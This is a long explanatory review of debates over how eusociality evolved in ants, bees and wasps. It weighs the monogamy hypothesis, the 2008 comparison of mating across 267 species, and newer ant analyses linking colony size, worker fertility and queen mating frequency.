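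da Silva (2024), in *Eusocial workers must evolve before maternal control*, objects to the order of events. A mother who underfeeds her daughters before they have any tendency to stay merely produces small females who leave and breed badly, so selection would act against her. Helping must therefore come first, and what explains it is kin selection on daughters. In his account, daughters first delayed leaving because conditions were poor or because they might take over the nest, and they helped while they waited. Only then could mothers begin to coerce them, and only after that could multiple mating spread.

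In *Reply to da Silva* (2024), Rees-Baylis, Pen and Kreider argue that helping can emerge without selection having favoured it beforehand. Their simulation allows this because selection does not act on what a small daughter would do as long as mothers produce only large ones. Random mutations can therefore build up a tendency to stay that shows only when a small daughter appears. So da Silva's order of events is not the only possible one, although his does not rely on chance to produce the first helpers.

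His second objection concerns the figure of 1.3 mates. He argues that no empirical evidence shows that the two-brood mechanism contributes to the evolution of workers. The mechanism also cannot apply to carpenter bees, whose females spend the winter unmated and so do not mate with surviving spring males. Yet one of the two species that Rees-Baylis and colleagues cite as realistic examples, *Ceratina calcarata*, is a small carpenter bee. The objection does not affect the runs with handicapped daughters and two mates in the same way, because helping in those runs depended on the mother's control of size.

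González-Forero and Peña (2021), in *Eusociality through conflict dissolution*, propose that mothers initially forced their daughters to help. If the extra help allows a mother to become much more fertile, each helper adds more siblings, until selection on daughters favors helping even without coercion. The conflict then disappears and daughters help voluntarily. If this happened, willing helpers in a living species would not be evidence that the first helpers were willing too.

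Boomsma raised a different objection in 2025, that Rees-Baylis and colleagues had modelled helpers like those of sweat bees, which never evolved the fixed castes his hypothesis covers. He distinguishes facultative altruism, where a female helps or breeds depending on circumstances, from obligate altruism, where she helps unconditionally. He does not dispute that maternal manipulation can explain facultative altruism, but argues that coercion cannot establish obligate altruism.

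Rees-Baylis and colleagues had anticipated this objection, writing that some of their scenarios meet the stricter definition because mothers manipulate small daughters into sterility. The claim has some support, since the mother fixes her daughter's size before adulthood, and larval food also determines caste in many insects with fixed castes. But in the main version, a breeder of size 2.83 still gathers about a third as much as a full-sized one, so the average helper of a doubly mated mother is handicapped, not sterile. Any daughter who leaves can also still mate.

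Boomsma also objects that the number of mates could not evolve in the model. Rees-Baylis and colleagues concede that if it could, single mating would plausibly evolve first, so that helping would in effect always arise in monogamous populations. They add that direct benefits of extra mates could prevent this. They conclude that helping could evolve without single mating, but Boomsma's hypothesis also includes the historical claim that helping evolved under single mating.

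### The measured benefit in a paper wasp

Viviana Di Pietro, Ricardo Caliari Oliveira and Tom Wenseleers measured how much early helpers add to a colony in *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* (2025). They collected 20 nests of the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*, which has no physically distinct castes. Each nest had one founding queen. To imitate daughters leaving to breed, they removed none, about a quarter or about half of the newly emerged workers until the colony began producing males and future queens. Twelve colonies, four in each group, survived to that stage.

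The output per worker did not depend on colony size, but total output rose more and more steeply with the proportion of daughters who stayed, because early workers help to raise further workers. In the study, each adult adds about 0.094 new individuals a day, and about 0.052 of the workers die each day. If all early offspring are daughters who stay, births exceed deaths and the workforce keeps growing. If half leave, each adult adds only 0.047 workers a day, too few to replace those that die.

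Di Pietro and colleagues then modelled a rare dominant gene that makes daughters stay early in the season. A father who carries it passes it to all his daughters, so they all stay if the queen mated only with him, but only half the family stays if a second male fathered the other half. When each added helper brings more benefit than the last, one family full of helpers produces more than two families half full of them, which gives single mating the advantage. Nonacs's argument for multiple mating works best when the first few helpers bring most of the benefit.

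In the model, helping could spread under single mating even when a helper raised no more young than a solitary mother, because starting to build a larger workforce early was enough. Helping could also spread under double or triple mating, but only if each adult was more productive. At the productivity measured in *P. gallicus*, helping spread only under single mating, and only if the colony switched to producing breeders before about 70 per cent of the season had passed. The living species switches at 71 per cent, though the model assumes that its solitary ancestor would have switched halfway through the season.

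The study therefore supports the view that single mating was necessary in practice, though not logically. The estimate comes from 12 colonies in one population of a lineage that has been social for about 50 million years. The model also assumes an ancestor that produced equal numbers of sons and daughters in spring, and its workforce would have grown more slowly than that of *P. gallicus*, whose early brood is all female. Di Pietro and colleagues deliberately left out nest inheritance, so their result does not contradict Nonacs's.

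### Before and after the loss of mating

The models fall on either side of the step at which workers lost the ability to mate.

| Model | Starting point | What can evolve | Effect of several mates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonacs (2011) | Females without helpers | Helpers who may inherit | Helping often spreads faster |
| Rees-Baylis and colleagues | Solitary mothers | Helpers, and their size | Helping possible if mothers handicap daughters |
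| Di Pietro and colleagues | Solitary mothers | Helpers | Helping needs higher productivity than measured |
| Olejarz and colleagues | Unmated workers who lay sons | Workers who lay nothing | Sterility sometimes spreads more easily |
| Davies and Gardner | Unmated workers who lay sons | Workers who lay fewer sons or none | Altruistic sterility never spreads more easily |

The first three models concern the origin of helping. Together they cast doubt on the idea that daughters would stay only under strict single mating, but Boomsma does not claim this. The last two concern workers who had already lost the ability to mate, and under the theory such workers should tolerate multiple mating anyway. Even if Olejarz and colleagues were entirely right about the loss of son-laying, queens could still have needed to mate only once for a worker caste to become fixed.

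The models hardly address that origin of fixed castes. Davies and Gardner briefly analyze how an unmated, sterile caste might arise, and Rees-Baylis and colleagues extend their conclusions to such castes without simulating workers who cannot mate. A direct test would start with helpers who can mate, let both that ability and the number of mates evolve, and see whether helpers ever lose the ability while queens have several mates.

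Boomsma considers it settled that the ancestors of ants, honeybees and yellowjackets were monogamous, based on the comparison of living species that Hughes and colleagues published in 2008. In *Reply to Boomsma* (2025), Rees-Baylis, Pen and Kreider argued that the evidence is inconclusive. Olejarz and colleagues had already questioned what the comparison could show about causes.

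## The 2008 comparison of 267 species

Boomsma's confidence that these lineages had monogamous founders is based on a comparison that Hughes, Oldroyd, Beekman and Ratnieks published in *Science* in May 2008. They recorded how many males queens mate with in 267 species of social ants, bees and wasps, and used the species' family tree to infer how many their ancestors mated with. They wanted to know whether close relatedness helped cause eusociality or only followed from it.

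### Cause or by-product

Edward O. Wilson, the founder of sociobiology, argued from 2005 onwards that relatedness was unimportant for the origin of eusociality. In his account, some females carry a gene that makes them cooperate, and the gene spreads because each of them does better in a group than alone, for instance where founding a nest alone is extremely risky. The females need not be related, but if the young tend to settle near where they hatched, the groups end up consisting of kin as a by-product. Some living species have colonies whose members are only distantly related, which seemed to support him.

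Hughes and colleagues reasoned that the number of mates could show whether helping could begin only among close relatives, because each extra father lowers relatedness among the offspring. If so, the first social females in each lineage should have mated once. Otherwise, they expected no connection between mating and the origin of social life.

The second expectation is less secure than the first, because "consequence" can mean two things. Early groups may have been genetically mixed and become families only later, in which case single mating at the base of every lineage would be a surprise. Or they may have been close families from the start, because a mother and her young are the easiest group to form, without that kinship affecting whether helping evolved. People who hold this view would expect single mating at the base just as Hamilton's followers do.

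Wilson's later position was close to the second view. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010), in *The evolution of eusociality*, accept that most colonies begin with one mated queen or one pair, and that grouping by family can speed the spread of genes for eusociality, but they deny that family grouping is a cause. They think the advantage of a nest that its occupants can defend drives the change, particularly if the nest takes a lot of work to build and is within reach of food.

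### Reading ancestors from living species

Hughes and colleagues used a count of nine origins of eusociality among ants, bees and wasps, and had mating data for all of these lineages except the allodapine bees. Most of the 267 species were monandrous. About a quarter showed low polyandry, with an effective mating frequency above one but below two, which means that some queens take a second mate or that the second mate fathers few of the offspring. High polyandry occurred in nine clades (groups made up of an ancestor and all its descendants).

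Ancestral state reconstruction estimates how many mates extinct queens had from the mating habits of living species and the evolutionary tree that connects them. Researchers assume that a trait changes at some rate along the branches, find the rate that makes the pattern in living species most probable, and use it to estimate how probable each state was at each fork. If ten species in a group are monandrous and one, on a twig far from the base, is polyandrous, the ancestor was almost certainly monandrous, since a single change explains the pattern. If the group instead splits at its base into a monandrous half and a polyandrous half, the ancestor's state is much less certain.

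For each lineage, Hughes and colleagues report the probability that the ancestor was not monandrous.

| Lineage | Living social species | Probability that the ancestor was not monandrous | Workers that have lost totipotency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphecid wasps | 1 | below 0.0001 | none |
| Sweat bees (*Augochlorella*, *Augochlora*) | many of 140 | 0.0014 | none |
| Sweat bees (*Halictus*) | most of 217 | 0.0014 | none |
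| Sweat bees (*Lasioglossum*) | most of 544 | 0.003 | none |
| Hover wasps | about 50 | 0.0026 | none |
| Honeybees, stingless bees and bumblebees | about 1,000 | 0.015 | yes |
| Paper wasps, yellowjackets and hornets | about 860 | 0.043 | in some species |
| Ants | about 12,000 | 0.034 | in some species |

High polyandry was an even less likely starting point, with a probability below 0.001 in every lineage. If the eight estimates are treated as independent, the probability that all eight ancestors were monandrous is about 90 per cent. The real uncertainty is larger, because that figure depends on the family tree and the assumptions about rates of change being correct.

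The smallest probabilities in the table are also less informative than they look. The sphecid lineage has one social species, so the estimate for its ancestor mostly reflects what that species does today. Sweat bee queens very rarely mate a second time, so a method based on living species could hardly give any other result. The tree also contained only eusocial species, so each reconstructed ancestor is the last one that the sampled social species share, and eusociality may have begun some time before it. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show whether monandry was already present in the solitary ancestors or evolved together with eusociality.

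The 2008 comparison included a similar reconstruction for the number of queens laying eggs at the same time, because extra queens lower relatedness just as extra mates do. One queen was the ancestral condition in the ants, the hover wasps, the honeybee group and the paper wasp group, with a probability of error of 0.6 per cent or less in each. The result for *Lasioglossum* was uncertain. Some paper wasps and hover wasps have several mated females in a nest, but these breed one after another, which dilutes relatedness less than breeding at the same time. The queen data bear more directly than the mating data on Wilson's original scenario, in which unrelated females nest together for mutual protection. Such groups would probably have several females laying at once, and there is little sign of that in the reconstruction.

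The evidence from other social animals was thinner but supported the same conclusion. Termite females generally mate with only one male, as do females of the few social shrimp species. Sociality evolved around 17 times in aphids, where one female produces the colony without mating. Biologists thought females of the one social ambrosia beetle probably mated with a single male, but they had no data.

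### Mates and workers' potential

Hughes and colleagues then separately tested the prediction that polyandry normally follows the loss of totipotency. Wilson's hypothesis gives no reason to expect this link. They used the published literature to score each species as 1 if its workers were totipotent and 0 if they were not.

Treating each species as a separate data point would have exaggerated the evidence. All honeybee species are polyandrous and none has totipotent workers, but they probably inherited both traits from one ancestor, so they are not several independent confirmations of the theory. The method of phylogenetically independent contrasts deals with this by comparing branches of the evolutionary tree instead of species. At each fork, it calculates how much the two branches differ in worker score and in mating. A regression then tests whether branches that differ in one trait also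 tend to differ in the other. A change that happened once, deep in the tree, therefore counts roughly once, however many species inherited it.

In species with totipotent workers, a smaller proportion of females mated several times (F(1, 184) = 7.53, P = 0.007) and the effective mating frequency was lower (F(1, 174) = 6.42, P = 0.012). Totipotent workers were also rarer in polyandrous species than in monandrous ones (F(1, 217) = 5.91, P = 0.016), and no highly polyandrous species had them.

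F compares the variation that the regression accounts for with the variation left over. These values imply that differences in worker totipotency account for only about 3 to 4 per cent of the variation in mating, a statistically detectable but weak link. The theory allows for a weak link because losing totipotency only removes an obstacle to multiple mating, and many lineages kept mating singly. Stingless bee workers, for example, cannot replace the queen, yet all stingless bee queens in the data set mate once. The theory's sharper prediction is that high polyandry should not occur with totipotent workers, and Hughes and colleagues found no case of it.

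That absence is stronger evidence if there were many opportunities for an exception. If the nine clades with high polyandry had arisen at random places on the tree, and lineages with totipotent workers made up half of it, the chance that none of the nine would fall among those lineages would be 1 in 512. If those lineages made up only a fifth of the tree, the chance would be 13 per cent. The contrasts are a more careful test of the same question, although biologists designed them for traits that vary continuously, such as body size, and they are imperfectly suited to traits scored as 1 or 0.

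### Which change came first

The association alone does not show which change came first. Living species could look much the same if workers had lost totipotency because queens had begun to mate with many males. Only three of the eight lineages could be informative about the order, because in the other five all females have remained totipotent and high polyandry never arose.

For the common ancestor of honeybees, stingless bees and bumblebees, the reconstruction gives a probability of only 0.015 that workers were totipotent and 0.0007 that queens were highly polyandrous. The ancestor therefore most likely had workers that could not become queens, and queens that mated once. The many mates of honeybee queens came later, as did the occasional second mate in some bumblebees.

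The common ancestor of the wasp lineage very probably had totipotent workers (0.969), as paper wasps still do. The ancestor of the yellowjackets and hornets, one branch of that lineage, very probably did not (0.015 for totipotent workers). Polyandry evolved later within that branch.

Ants also began with totipotent workers (probability 0.983) and lost totipotency more than once. Workers had probably already lost it in the common ancestor of all ants outside the ponerines (the probability that they were still totipotent is 0.03), and polyandry evolved several times among that ancestor's descendants. The ponerines are a large group with many species that live in simple colonies. One ponerine genus, *Pachycondyla*, includes polyandrous species, and its workers lost totipotency early in the genus's history.

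Hughes and colleagues write that totipotency disappeared "prior to or concurrently with" the evolution of polyandry. Reconstruction assigns changes to branches of the tree, and a branch can represent millions of years. When two changes fall on the same branch, the method cannot tell which came first. Polyandry could then have appeared shortly before workers lost the ability to mate, and could even have hastened the loss. The comparison is evidence against long periods in which queens had many mates and workers could still become queens, but it does not exclude short ones. The paper's closing remark that polyandry seems to have evolved after the point of no return is therefore slightly stronger than the comparison supports.

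A comparison of living social species also leaves out lineages that stopped being social. If queens in some early lineage took many mates and their daughters responded by leaving to breed, that lineage would have gone back to solitary life and be missing from the data. Such a history would fit the theory, but nobody could recover it from these 267 species.

### The scoring of workers

The order inferred for each lineage depends on the scores, many of which were assumed rather than observed. Where the literature did not report whether workers could mate, Hughes and colleagues assumed that they could not if queens and workers differed in form. They justified this by noting that the loss of mating almost always comes with the evolution of physically distinct workers.

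This rule could misclassify a species that has distinct castes but whose workers can still mate. If the queens of such a species mate once, scoring its workers as non-totipotent makes the association look weaker than it is. If they mate with many males, the same mistake hides an exception to the main finding. The claim that no highly polyandrous species has totipotent workers therefore depends on the evidence about workers in the polyandrous species, which needs checking case by case.

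Bumblebees are the obvious possible exception to the rule, since their workers can sometimes still mate. How they are scored affects more than their own genus, because they belong to one of the three lineages that inform the order. If the common ancestor of honeybees, stingless bees and bumblebees had workers like those of bumblebees, then honeybee workers lost totipotency on the honeybees' own branch or on one shared with only some of their relatives. Polyandry might have arisen on that same branch, in which case the order there could not be determined. The bumblebee evidence does not show that the ancestor was like this, and being able to mate in unusual circumstances is much less than having a regular alternative to helping. But the figure of 0.015 was calculated as if the question were settled, and it is not fully settled.

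A similar doubt applies to the ants, because Turner and colleagues estimate that ant workers have sometimes regained the ability to mate, which makes it harder to infer what ancestral workers were like.

Scientific American's *Monogamy Is Responsible for the Evolution of Bees* reported that polyandry had appeared only where workers had become "permanently sterile". But the study scored totipotency, the ability to breed as a queen, rather than sterility, so its finding also covers honeybee workers, who can still lay male eggs.

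### Were the ancestors monandrous anyway?

Wilson responded to the study in the same Scientific American article. He objected that it lacked data on many lineages that never became eusocial, and that polyandry in social species has explanations unrelated to kin selection. Two years later, Nowak and colleagues made both objections in more detail.

They object that the first test had no controls. Solitary bees and wasps may also mate once, for reasons unrelated to helping, such as the risk of predation on long mating excursions. If most solitary females mate once, social lineages will usually have monandrous ancestors whether or not monandry helped them to become social. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* makes the same point by comparison with haplodiploidy. All eight lineages also had haplodiploid ancestors, because all ants, bees and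 wasps are haplodiploid, but that isn't evidence that haplodiploidy was necessary for eusociality.

The strength of this evidence depends on how common monandry was among solitary lineages. Let f be the share of those lineages that were monandrous, and suppose that mating had no influence on which of them became social. The probability that all eight independent origins had monandrous ancestors is then f⁸. If half of the solitary lineages were monandrous, this is 0.4 per cent, and the result would be strong evidence for the monogamy hypothesis. At 70 per cent it is about 6 per cent. At 90 per cent it is 43 per cent, and at 95 per cent it is 66 per cent, so the result would be unsurprising even if mating had no influence. If the eight lineages inherited single mating from one distant ancestor, they are not eight separate pieces of evidence.

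The dispute therefore depends on how common polyandry was among solitary ancestors, and the evidence on that is poor. Nowak and colleagues call it "logical to suppose" that solitary females mate once, but give no figures. Boomsma comes closest to an answer, writing that no study has documented polyandry as more than "a fringe phenomenon" in sweat bees, allodapine bees, orchid bees, hover wasps or paper wasps. These groups include solitary species and species with simple societies, and the orchid bees are the closest relatives of the honeybees, stingless bees and bumblebees. Boomsma uses this point against models in which helping evolves under multiple mating. It is a good argument against them because there are few real candidates for a scenario that starts from polyandrous mothers.

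The rarer polyandry is among the relatives of social insects, the less the eight monandrous ancestors support the 2008 inference that monandry mattered, because those ancestors were more likely to be monandrous anyway. A lack of documented polyandry in solitary species is weak evidence that it is rare if few of those species have been examined. Some solitary species are also poor controls. Sweat bees have gone back from social to solitary life perhaps as many as 12 times, so a solitary sweat bee that mates once may have inherited the habit from social ancestors.

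Bourke (2023) still takes it as established that societies with fixed castes began with a single, outbred, monogamous mother, in termites as well as in ants, bees and wasps. The objection is only to what that fact can prove. If f is high, monandry could still be necessary, but it would have been so common that this comparison could not show its importance. Evidence on the causal question would then have to come from elsewhere, such as the measurements of how much *Polistes gallicus* helpers contribute in *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality*.

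Nowak and colleagues do not provide a test either. They model a gene that makes daughters stay in the nest, and conclude that relatedness does not drive the origin of eusociality in their model. In their numerical example, a queen with at least two workers lays eggs eight times as fast as a solitary mother and dies at a tenth of the rate, and selection favors eusociality if each of her offspring stays with a probability between about 0.36 and 0.9. But that version is asexual, so all members of a colony are clones. In the version with males, every queen mates once. Relatedness does not vary in either version, so the model cannot show what would happen to the gene if queens had two mates.

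They also point out that none of the roughly 70,000 known species of parasitoid wasps and their relatives has become eusocial, although all are haplodiploid. If many of these species also mate only once, single mating is not enough to produce colonies, though Boomsma never claimed it was.

The objection about controls is weaker against the second test, because high polyandry evolved nine times and so there is variation to explain. Single mating among ancestors does not explain why all nine cases are in lineages whose workers cannot become queens. Nowak and colleagues therefore need a separate explanation, and they argue that in species with exceptionally large colonies, a queen needs several mates to store enough sperm.

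Queens of large colonies may need more sperm, which would account for extra mates regardless of what workers could do instead of helping. Hughes and colleagues could answer that workers must still tolerate the lower relatedness. But species with totipotent workers mostly live in small colonies, whose queens have little need of extra sperm, so high polyandry would be missing from those species even if colony size were the whole explanation. The 2008 analysis compared mating with workers' ability to breed as queens and did not take colony size into account, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

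## Newer data on ants: reversals and colony size

Turner and colleagues collected colony sizes and more direct evidence of workers' abilities for ants, both of which the 2008 comparison lacked. They searched the literature on every species with a known colony size or number of mates, and graded the workers of 546 species on the four-step scale from full reproductive potential to none. If nobody had described a species' workers, they used the grade of its relatives, but only in genera with no known variation. They also repeated the analyses using only the species with direct descriptions.

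Two results from Turner and colleagues seem to count against the 2008 finding. In some ant lineages, workers lost the ability to mate and later regained it, and workers' abilities did not correlate with the number of males that queens mate with. The team also found that colony size is linked to both traits, which could explain the 2008 pattern even if workers' alternatives to helping had no effect.

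### Four grades and 400 trees

Workers can produce only sons in 47 per cent of the species and no offspring at all in 42 per cent. The remaining 11 per cent have workers who can produce both sons and daughters, including 1 per cent that do so by cloning. Turner and colleagues left the clonal species out of their later analyses, along with hybrids, species that live as parasites in other ants' colonies, and species that form vast networks of connected nests.

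Biologists have resolved the ant family tree only to the level of genera, so Turner and colleagues ran most of their analyses on 400 candidate trees, 100 from each of four ways of building them, and pooled the results. If a conclusion depends on how the species within a genus are related, results differ between trees and the pooled estimate is less certain.

Several models of how the grades change were compared to test whether workers lost their abilities one step at a time. Four grades allow 12 possible changes. One model permitted all 12, and a strictly stepwise model permitted only the six between neighbouring grades. Two others also permitted the remaining six, but at lower rates. The best-supported model was stepwise except for a direct jump from full potential to none. Most lineages on the way to sterile workers therefore passed through a stage in which workers could produce only sons.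 In theory, that stage is already enough for queens to start mating with several males.

The same data give an estimate of what the workers of the ancestral ant could do.

| What workers can produce | Share of living species | Probability for the ancestral ant | Credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sons and daughters, with no more fertile queen caste | 11% (with the next row) | 0.59 | below 0.01 to 0.97 |
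| Sons and daughters, but fewer than a queen | | 0.11 | below 0.01 to 0.63 |
| Sons only | 47% | 0.11 | below 0.01 to 0.45 |
| Nothing | 42% | 0.13 | below 0.01 to 0.71 |

(Turner and colleagues also give separate figures of 8 and 12 per cent for the first two rows. These add up to more than 11 per cent, so they cannot both be shares of all the species.)

Full potential is the most likely state, but every interval extends almost to zero, so the question remains open. Adding the first two rows gives a probability of about 0.70 that ancestral workers could mate, whereas the 2008 reconstruction gave 0.983. One likely reason for the difference is that the newer model lets workers regain abilities easily, so living species provide less information about distant ancestors. Turner and colleagues suggest adding other insects to the analysis. The ants' closest relatives include the scolioid wasps,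 all of which are solitary. Adding such species would probably raise the estimate, because a solitary female has to mate to have daughters.

If ancestral ant workers were already unable to mate, multiple mating would have evolved after the loss of worker mating in nearly every ant lineage, and that order would not be evidence that multiple mating required the loss.

Ancestral workers probably did not breed beside a queen, whether or not they were able to. The reconstruction gives a probability of 0.78, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.99, that they had no offspring in a normal colony. This is close to what one would guess from living ants, since workers have no offspring in normal colonies of 95 per cent of species. The estimate also partly reflects the scoring, because Turner and colleagues counted gamergates, mated workers who lay a colony's eggs, as queens. The theory depends on what a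 worker could gain by leaving or taking over, even if she seldom does either. An ancestral worker who laid nothing while her mother lived, but could mate and replace her, still had an alternative to helping, and her mother's multiple mating would have made it more attractive.

One of the smaller results bears on Hughes and colleagues' assumption that workers who differ in form from queens cannot mate. Turner and colleagues divided the head width of queens by that of the smallest workers, and found ratios from 0.84 in a harvester ant to 7.03 in a driver ant. In the 32 species with data on both traits, this ratio did not correlate significantly with workers' reproductive potential. The sample is small and head width is only one aspect of form, but the result gives some reason to distrust scores based on appearance alone.

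### Abilities lost and regained

The estimates of about 16 losses and 5 regains of worker mating, and of 17 origins and 20 losses of complete sterility, are averages over the trees. Complete sterility can be lost more often than it arises because many lineages can inherit it from a single origin, and several of them can then lose it independently.

These counts are less certain than they look, because the same living species often fit two histories equally well. Suppose groups B and C are each other's closest relatives, A is more distantly related to both, and only B has workers who can mate. Workers may have lost the ability before A split off and regained it in B, or they may have lost it separately in A and C. Both histories involve two changes, so the choice between them depends on how easily workers can regain the ability in the model. Relationships within genera are also uncertain,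 and a candidate tree that scatters closely related, similar species will show more changes than took place.

This matters for the order of events proposed in 2008. In the first history, workers stopped mating long before the groups separated, so any multiple mating in those groups clearly came later. In the second, workers stopped mating on the same branch on which queens may have begun to mate with several males, so reconstruction cannot show which change came first. If workers in some of the five apparent reversals never lost the ability to mate, some of the losses happened later than the reconstruction suggests, and closer to the origin of multiple mating.

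If the reversals are real, they count against Boomsma and Gawne's claim about mating helpers, but they are not returns to solitary life. Parasitic ants come closest to such a return, but they still need a host. Turner and colleagues, who left them out of the counts, compare them to transmissible cancers, which are cells that have escaped from an animal's body and now live on other animals, sometimes of another species.

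Turner argues in her doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Cooperation and Division of Labour in Insects*, that ants can lose superorganismality whether it is defined by sterile workers or by distinct queens and workers. Worker sterility has evolved about 17 times in ants and been lost even more often. Several species have also lost their queens, and mated workers called gamergates now breed in their place. Turner warns against calling this loss of queens a reversion, since that would imply that the ancestors of ants lived in groups without distinct castes, as many wasps do. They may instead have become superorganisms directly from solitary life.

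The 20 losses of complete sterility have little bearing on the 2008 finding. In most of them, workers probably went from laying no eggs to laying eggs that become sons, and neither kind of worker can start a colony. The 5 cases where workers regained the ability to mate matter more, because a worker who can mate has an alternative to helping. If the theory is right, workers should regain this ability mainly where queens mate once. Turner and colleagues tested whether workers' abilities evolved together with colony size and with the number of queens, but not with the number of mates per queen.

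### Worker ability and the number of mates

They did test for a simple correlation between worker ability and effective mating frequency in the 60 species with data on both traits, and found none (the test statistic, which works like a P value, was 0.95). Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, had found that queens mate with more males in species whose workers are not totipotent.

The two results are compatible because the 2008 claim concerns a threshold. Under the theory, high polyandry should be absent from species whose workers can mate. It makes no prediction about whether queens mate more often in species with sterile workers than in species whose workers lay sons, since neither kind of worker can leave and breed. But nearly nine in ten ant species belong to one of those two groups, so the difference between them has the most influence on a correlation across all four grades.

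Fitting a straight line across grades of worker reproductive potential can completely hide a threshold. In an invented set of 60 species, six have workers who can mate (two with full potential and four with reduced potential), and all six have singly mated queens. In another 29 species, workers lay only sons and queens average 3.2 mates. In the remaining 25, workers are sterile and queens average 2 mates. The rule holds without exception, since no species with mating workers has a multiply mated queen, but a straight line fitted through the four grades is almost exactly flat.

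Six is also a realistic number, because if species with mating workers were as common among the 60 as among ants overall, there would be six or seven. A later chapter of Turner's thesis, using slightly different criteria, counts only 38 ant species with mating workers out of 418, which would give five or six. They may be rarer still among species with mating data, since those data come from *Larger colony sizes favoured the evolution of more worker castes in ants* (Bell-Roberts, Turner and colleagues, 2024), whose own analysis excluded species in which gamergates had replaced the queens.

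Even if none of the six species had high polyandry (more than two effective mates), that would be weak evidence. Bell-Roberts and colleagues found high polyandry in 33 per cent of the 126 ant species with data. If workers' reproductive abilities made no difference, six species would all have two effective mates or fewer about 9 per cent of the time (0.67 to the sixth power), and more often if some were close relatives.

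The sample is also too small to reliably detect an association as weak as the one Hughes and colleagues found, which accounted for about 3.6 per cent of the variation in mating frequency. With 60 independent species, an ordinary test would detect a link of that size only about three times in ten. A null result is therefore likely even if the 2008 association is real, so the ant data do not contradict it, though they also provide no independent confirmation.

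### Colony size as a common cause

Turner and colleagues found in 221 species that workers tend to have lost more of their abilities in species with larger colonies. Bell-Roberts and colleagues found in 109 species that queens in larger colonies also tend to have more mates, and Turner and colleagues found the same in 57 species, using largely the same data. If large colonies caused both workers to stop mating and queens to take more mates, the two traits would occur together even if neither affected the other.

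Bourke explains why colony size and the loss of worker reproduction might promote each other. Conflict over who breeds uses up a colony's time and energy, so a colony that suppresses it can raise more workers. As the colony grows, a worker loses her chance of replacing the queen and much of her power to dominate her nestmates by force or to decide her own caste as a larva. Selection for workers to keep their reproductive abilities then weakens. This argument is part of the size-complexity hypothesis, the idea that larger groups favour a greater division of labour.

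Turner and colleagues used three methods to test which change came first. The first, path analysis, compares diagrams whose arrows show which traits influence which. Each diagram implies that certain traits should be unrelated once others are held constant, and the analysis ranks the diagrams by how well the data fit those implications. In 44 species, it supported arrows in both directions, from colony size to worker ability and from worker ability to colony size. Each change may have favoured the other, as Bourke suggests, or 44 species may have been too few to settle the direction.

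Turner and colleagues divided colonies into small and large at a median of 214 workers, and workers into those who can mate and those who cannot. They tested whether the rate at which one trait changes depends on the state of the other. Across 124 species, workers in large colonies lost the ability to mate more often than workers in small ones, who rarely lost it, and workers regained it mostly in small colonies. Losing the ability to mate did not seem to affect how often colonies became large. On their scale, the evidence is positive but not strong, and the data are very roughly 4 to 16 times as probable if the two traits evolve together as if they evolve separately. They found no such link between colony size and complete sterility.

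The third method, ancestral state reconstruction, gave only weak evidence. The thesis reports that ancestors in lineages where workers stopped mating had colonies of about 700 workers, compared with about 250 in lineages where workers kept the ability. Both estimates have very wide ranges, the first from 25 to about 20,000, and the difference was not significant. Turner and colleagues describe their conclusions about causes as robust to all three methods, which is too strong for the loss of worker mating. The thesis also includes a path analysis that divides species only by whether workers can mate. It found stronger and more consistent support for the loss of mating ability leading to larger colonies, whereas the transition-rate test supports larger colonies leading to the loss. There is therefore fairly good evidence that colony size and worker mating are linked, but not for which one affects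 the other.

The link between colony size and mating frequency has a similar problem. Bell-Roberts and colleagues compared colony size, mating frequency and the number of queens as explanations for why some ants have several physical types of worker, and colony size was the best. Several worker types evolved only in lineages with large colonies, whose ancestors averaged about 1,000 workers, compared with about 280 in lineages that kept one type. Queens with more mates also tended to have more types of worker, but colony size accounted for this in most of the analyses. However, all four diagrams they compared included an arrow from colony size to mating frequency, because larger colonies probably face more disease and a genetically mixed workforce may offer some protection against it. The comparison therefore assumed that colonies grew before queens took more mates, and did not test it.

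Colony size probably does not explain the whole of the 2008 association. If it were the only connection between worker ability and mating frequency, the correlation between those two traits would be the product of their separate correlations with colony size. Bell-Roberts and colleagues found that colony size and mating frequency share about 8 per cent of their variation, a correlation of about 0.28. The 2008 association corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19, so colony size would need a correlation of about 0.67 with worker ability to produce it. The link Turner and colleagues found looks much weaker. A correlation of 0.67 would be unmistakable in 221 species, but theirs had a test statistic of 0.015.

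This calculation is only a rough guide. It combines ants with a data set that also included bees and wasps, and errors in measuring colony size would make its correlations with other traits look weaker than they are. The calculation also covers only the average association, so colony size could still explain why high polyandry is completely absent from species with totipotent workers.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need species in which small colonies and mating workers do not go together, and many ants fit this description. Half of the ant species with data have 300 workers or fewer, and at most about a tenth have workers who can mate, so in most species with small colonies the workers cannot mate. If workers' ability to mate matters, queens in those species should mate with several males more often than queens in equally small colonies whose workers can still mate. If only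 colony size matters, there should be no difference. But the comparison would again rest on the few species with mating workers in which researchers have counted the queens' mates.

### Other ant comparisons

Other recent studies of ants agree that colony size and the division of labour go together, but disagree about which drives which. In *Colony size predicts division of labour in attine ants*, Ferguson-Gow, Sumner and colleagues (2014) found that, in one ant tribe, species with larger colonies have more variable workers and a greater difference between queens and workers. Vizueta and colleagues extended the pattern in a 2025 study of 163 ant genomes, in which larger colonies went with sterile workers and relatively larger queens. According to Turner and colleagues, Vizueta and colleagues did not test cause and effect.

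Arthur Matte and Adria LeBoeuf, also in 2025, could not tell whether larger colonies led to a greater size difference between queens and workers or the reverse. Their analysis included how larvae are fed, which Turner and colleagues left out. According to Linksvayer's summary in *Social control drove ant evolution* (2025), they concluded that queens and workers became more different as colonies gained more control over how larvae develop. On this view, colony size may partly be a proxy for that control.

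Meurville, Silvestro and LeBoeuf (2025), in *Ecological change and conflict reduction led to a social circulatory system*, studied trophallaxis, the passing of regurgitated food from mouth to mouth. According to Turner and colleagues, the study found that trophallaxis evolved in ants after workers lost the ability to breed, and that it then helped colonies to grow. That puts the loss of worker breeding before large colonies. But Meurville and colleagues tested only that direction, and scored species only by whether they have gamergates. Like Turner and colleagues, they inferred that the ancestral ant had workers with full reproductive potential.

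| Ant comparison | Trait compared with colony size | Which change came first |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-Roberts and colleagues | Types of worker | Larger colonies |
| Turner and colleagues | Loss of worker mating | Larger colonies in one test, either in another |
| Matte and LeBoeuf | Size difference between queens and workers | Undecided |
| Meurville and colleagues | Loss of worker mating | Loss of worker mating, the only direction tested |
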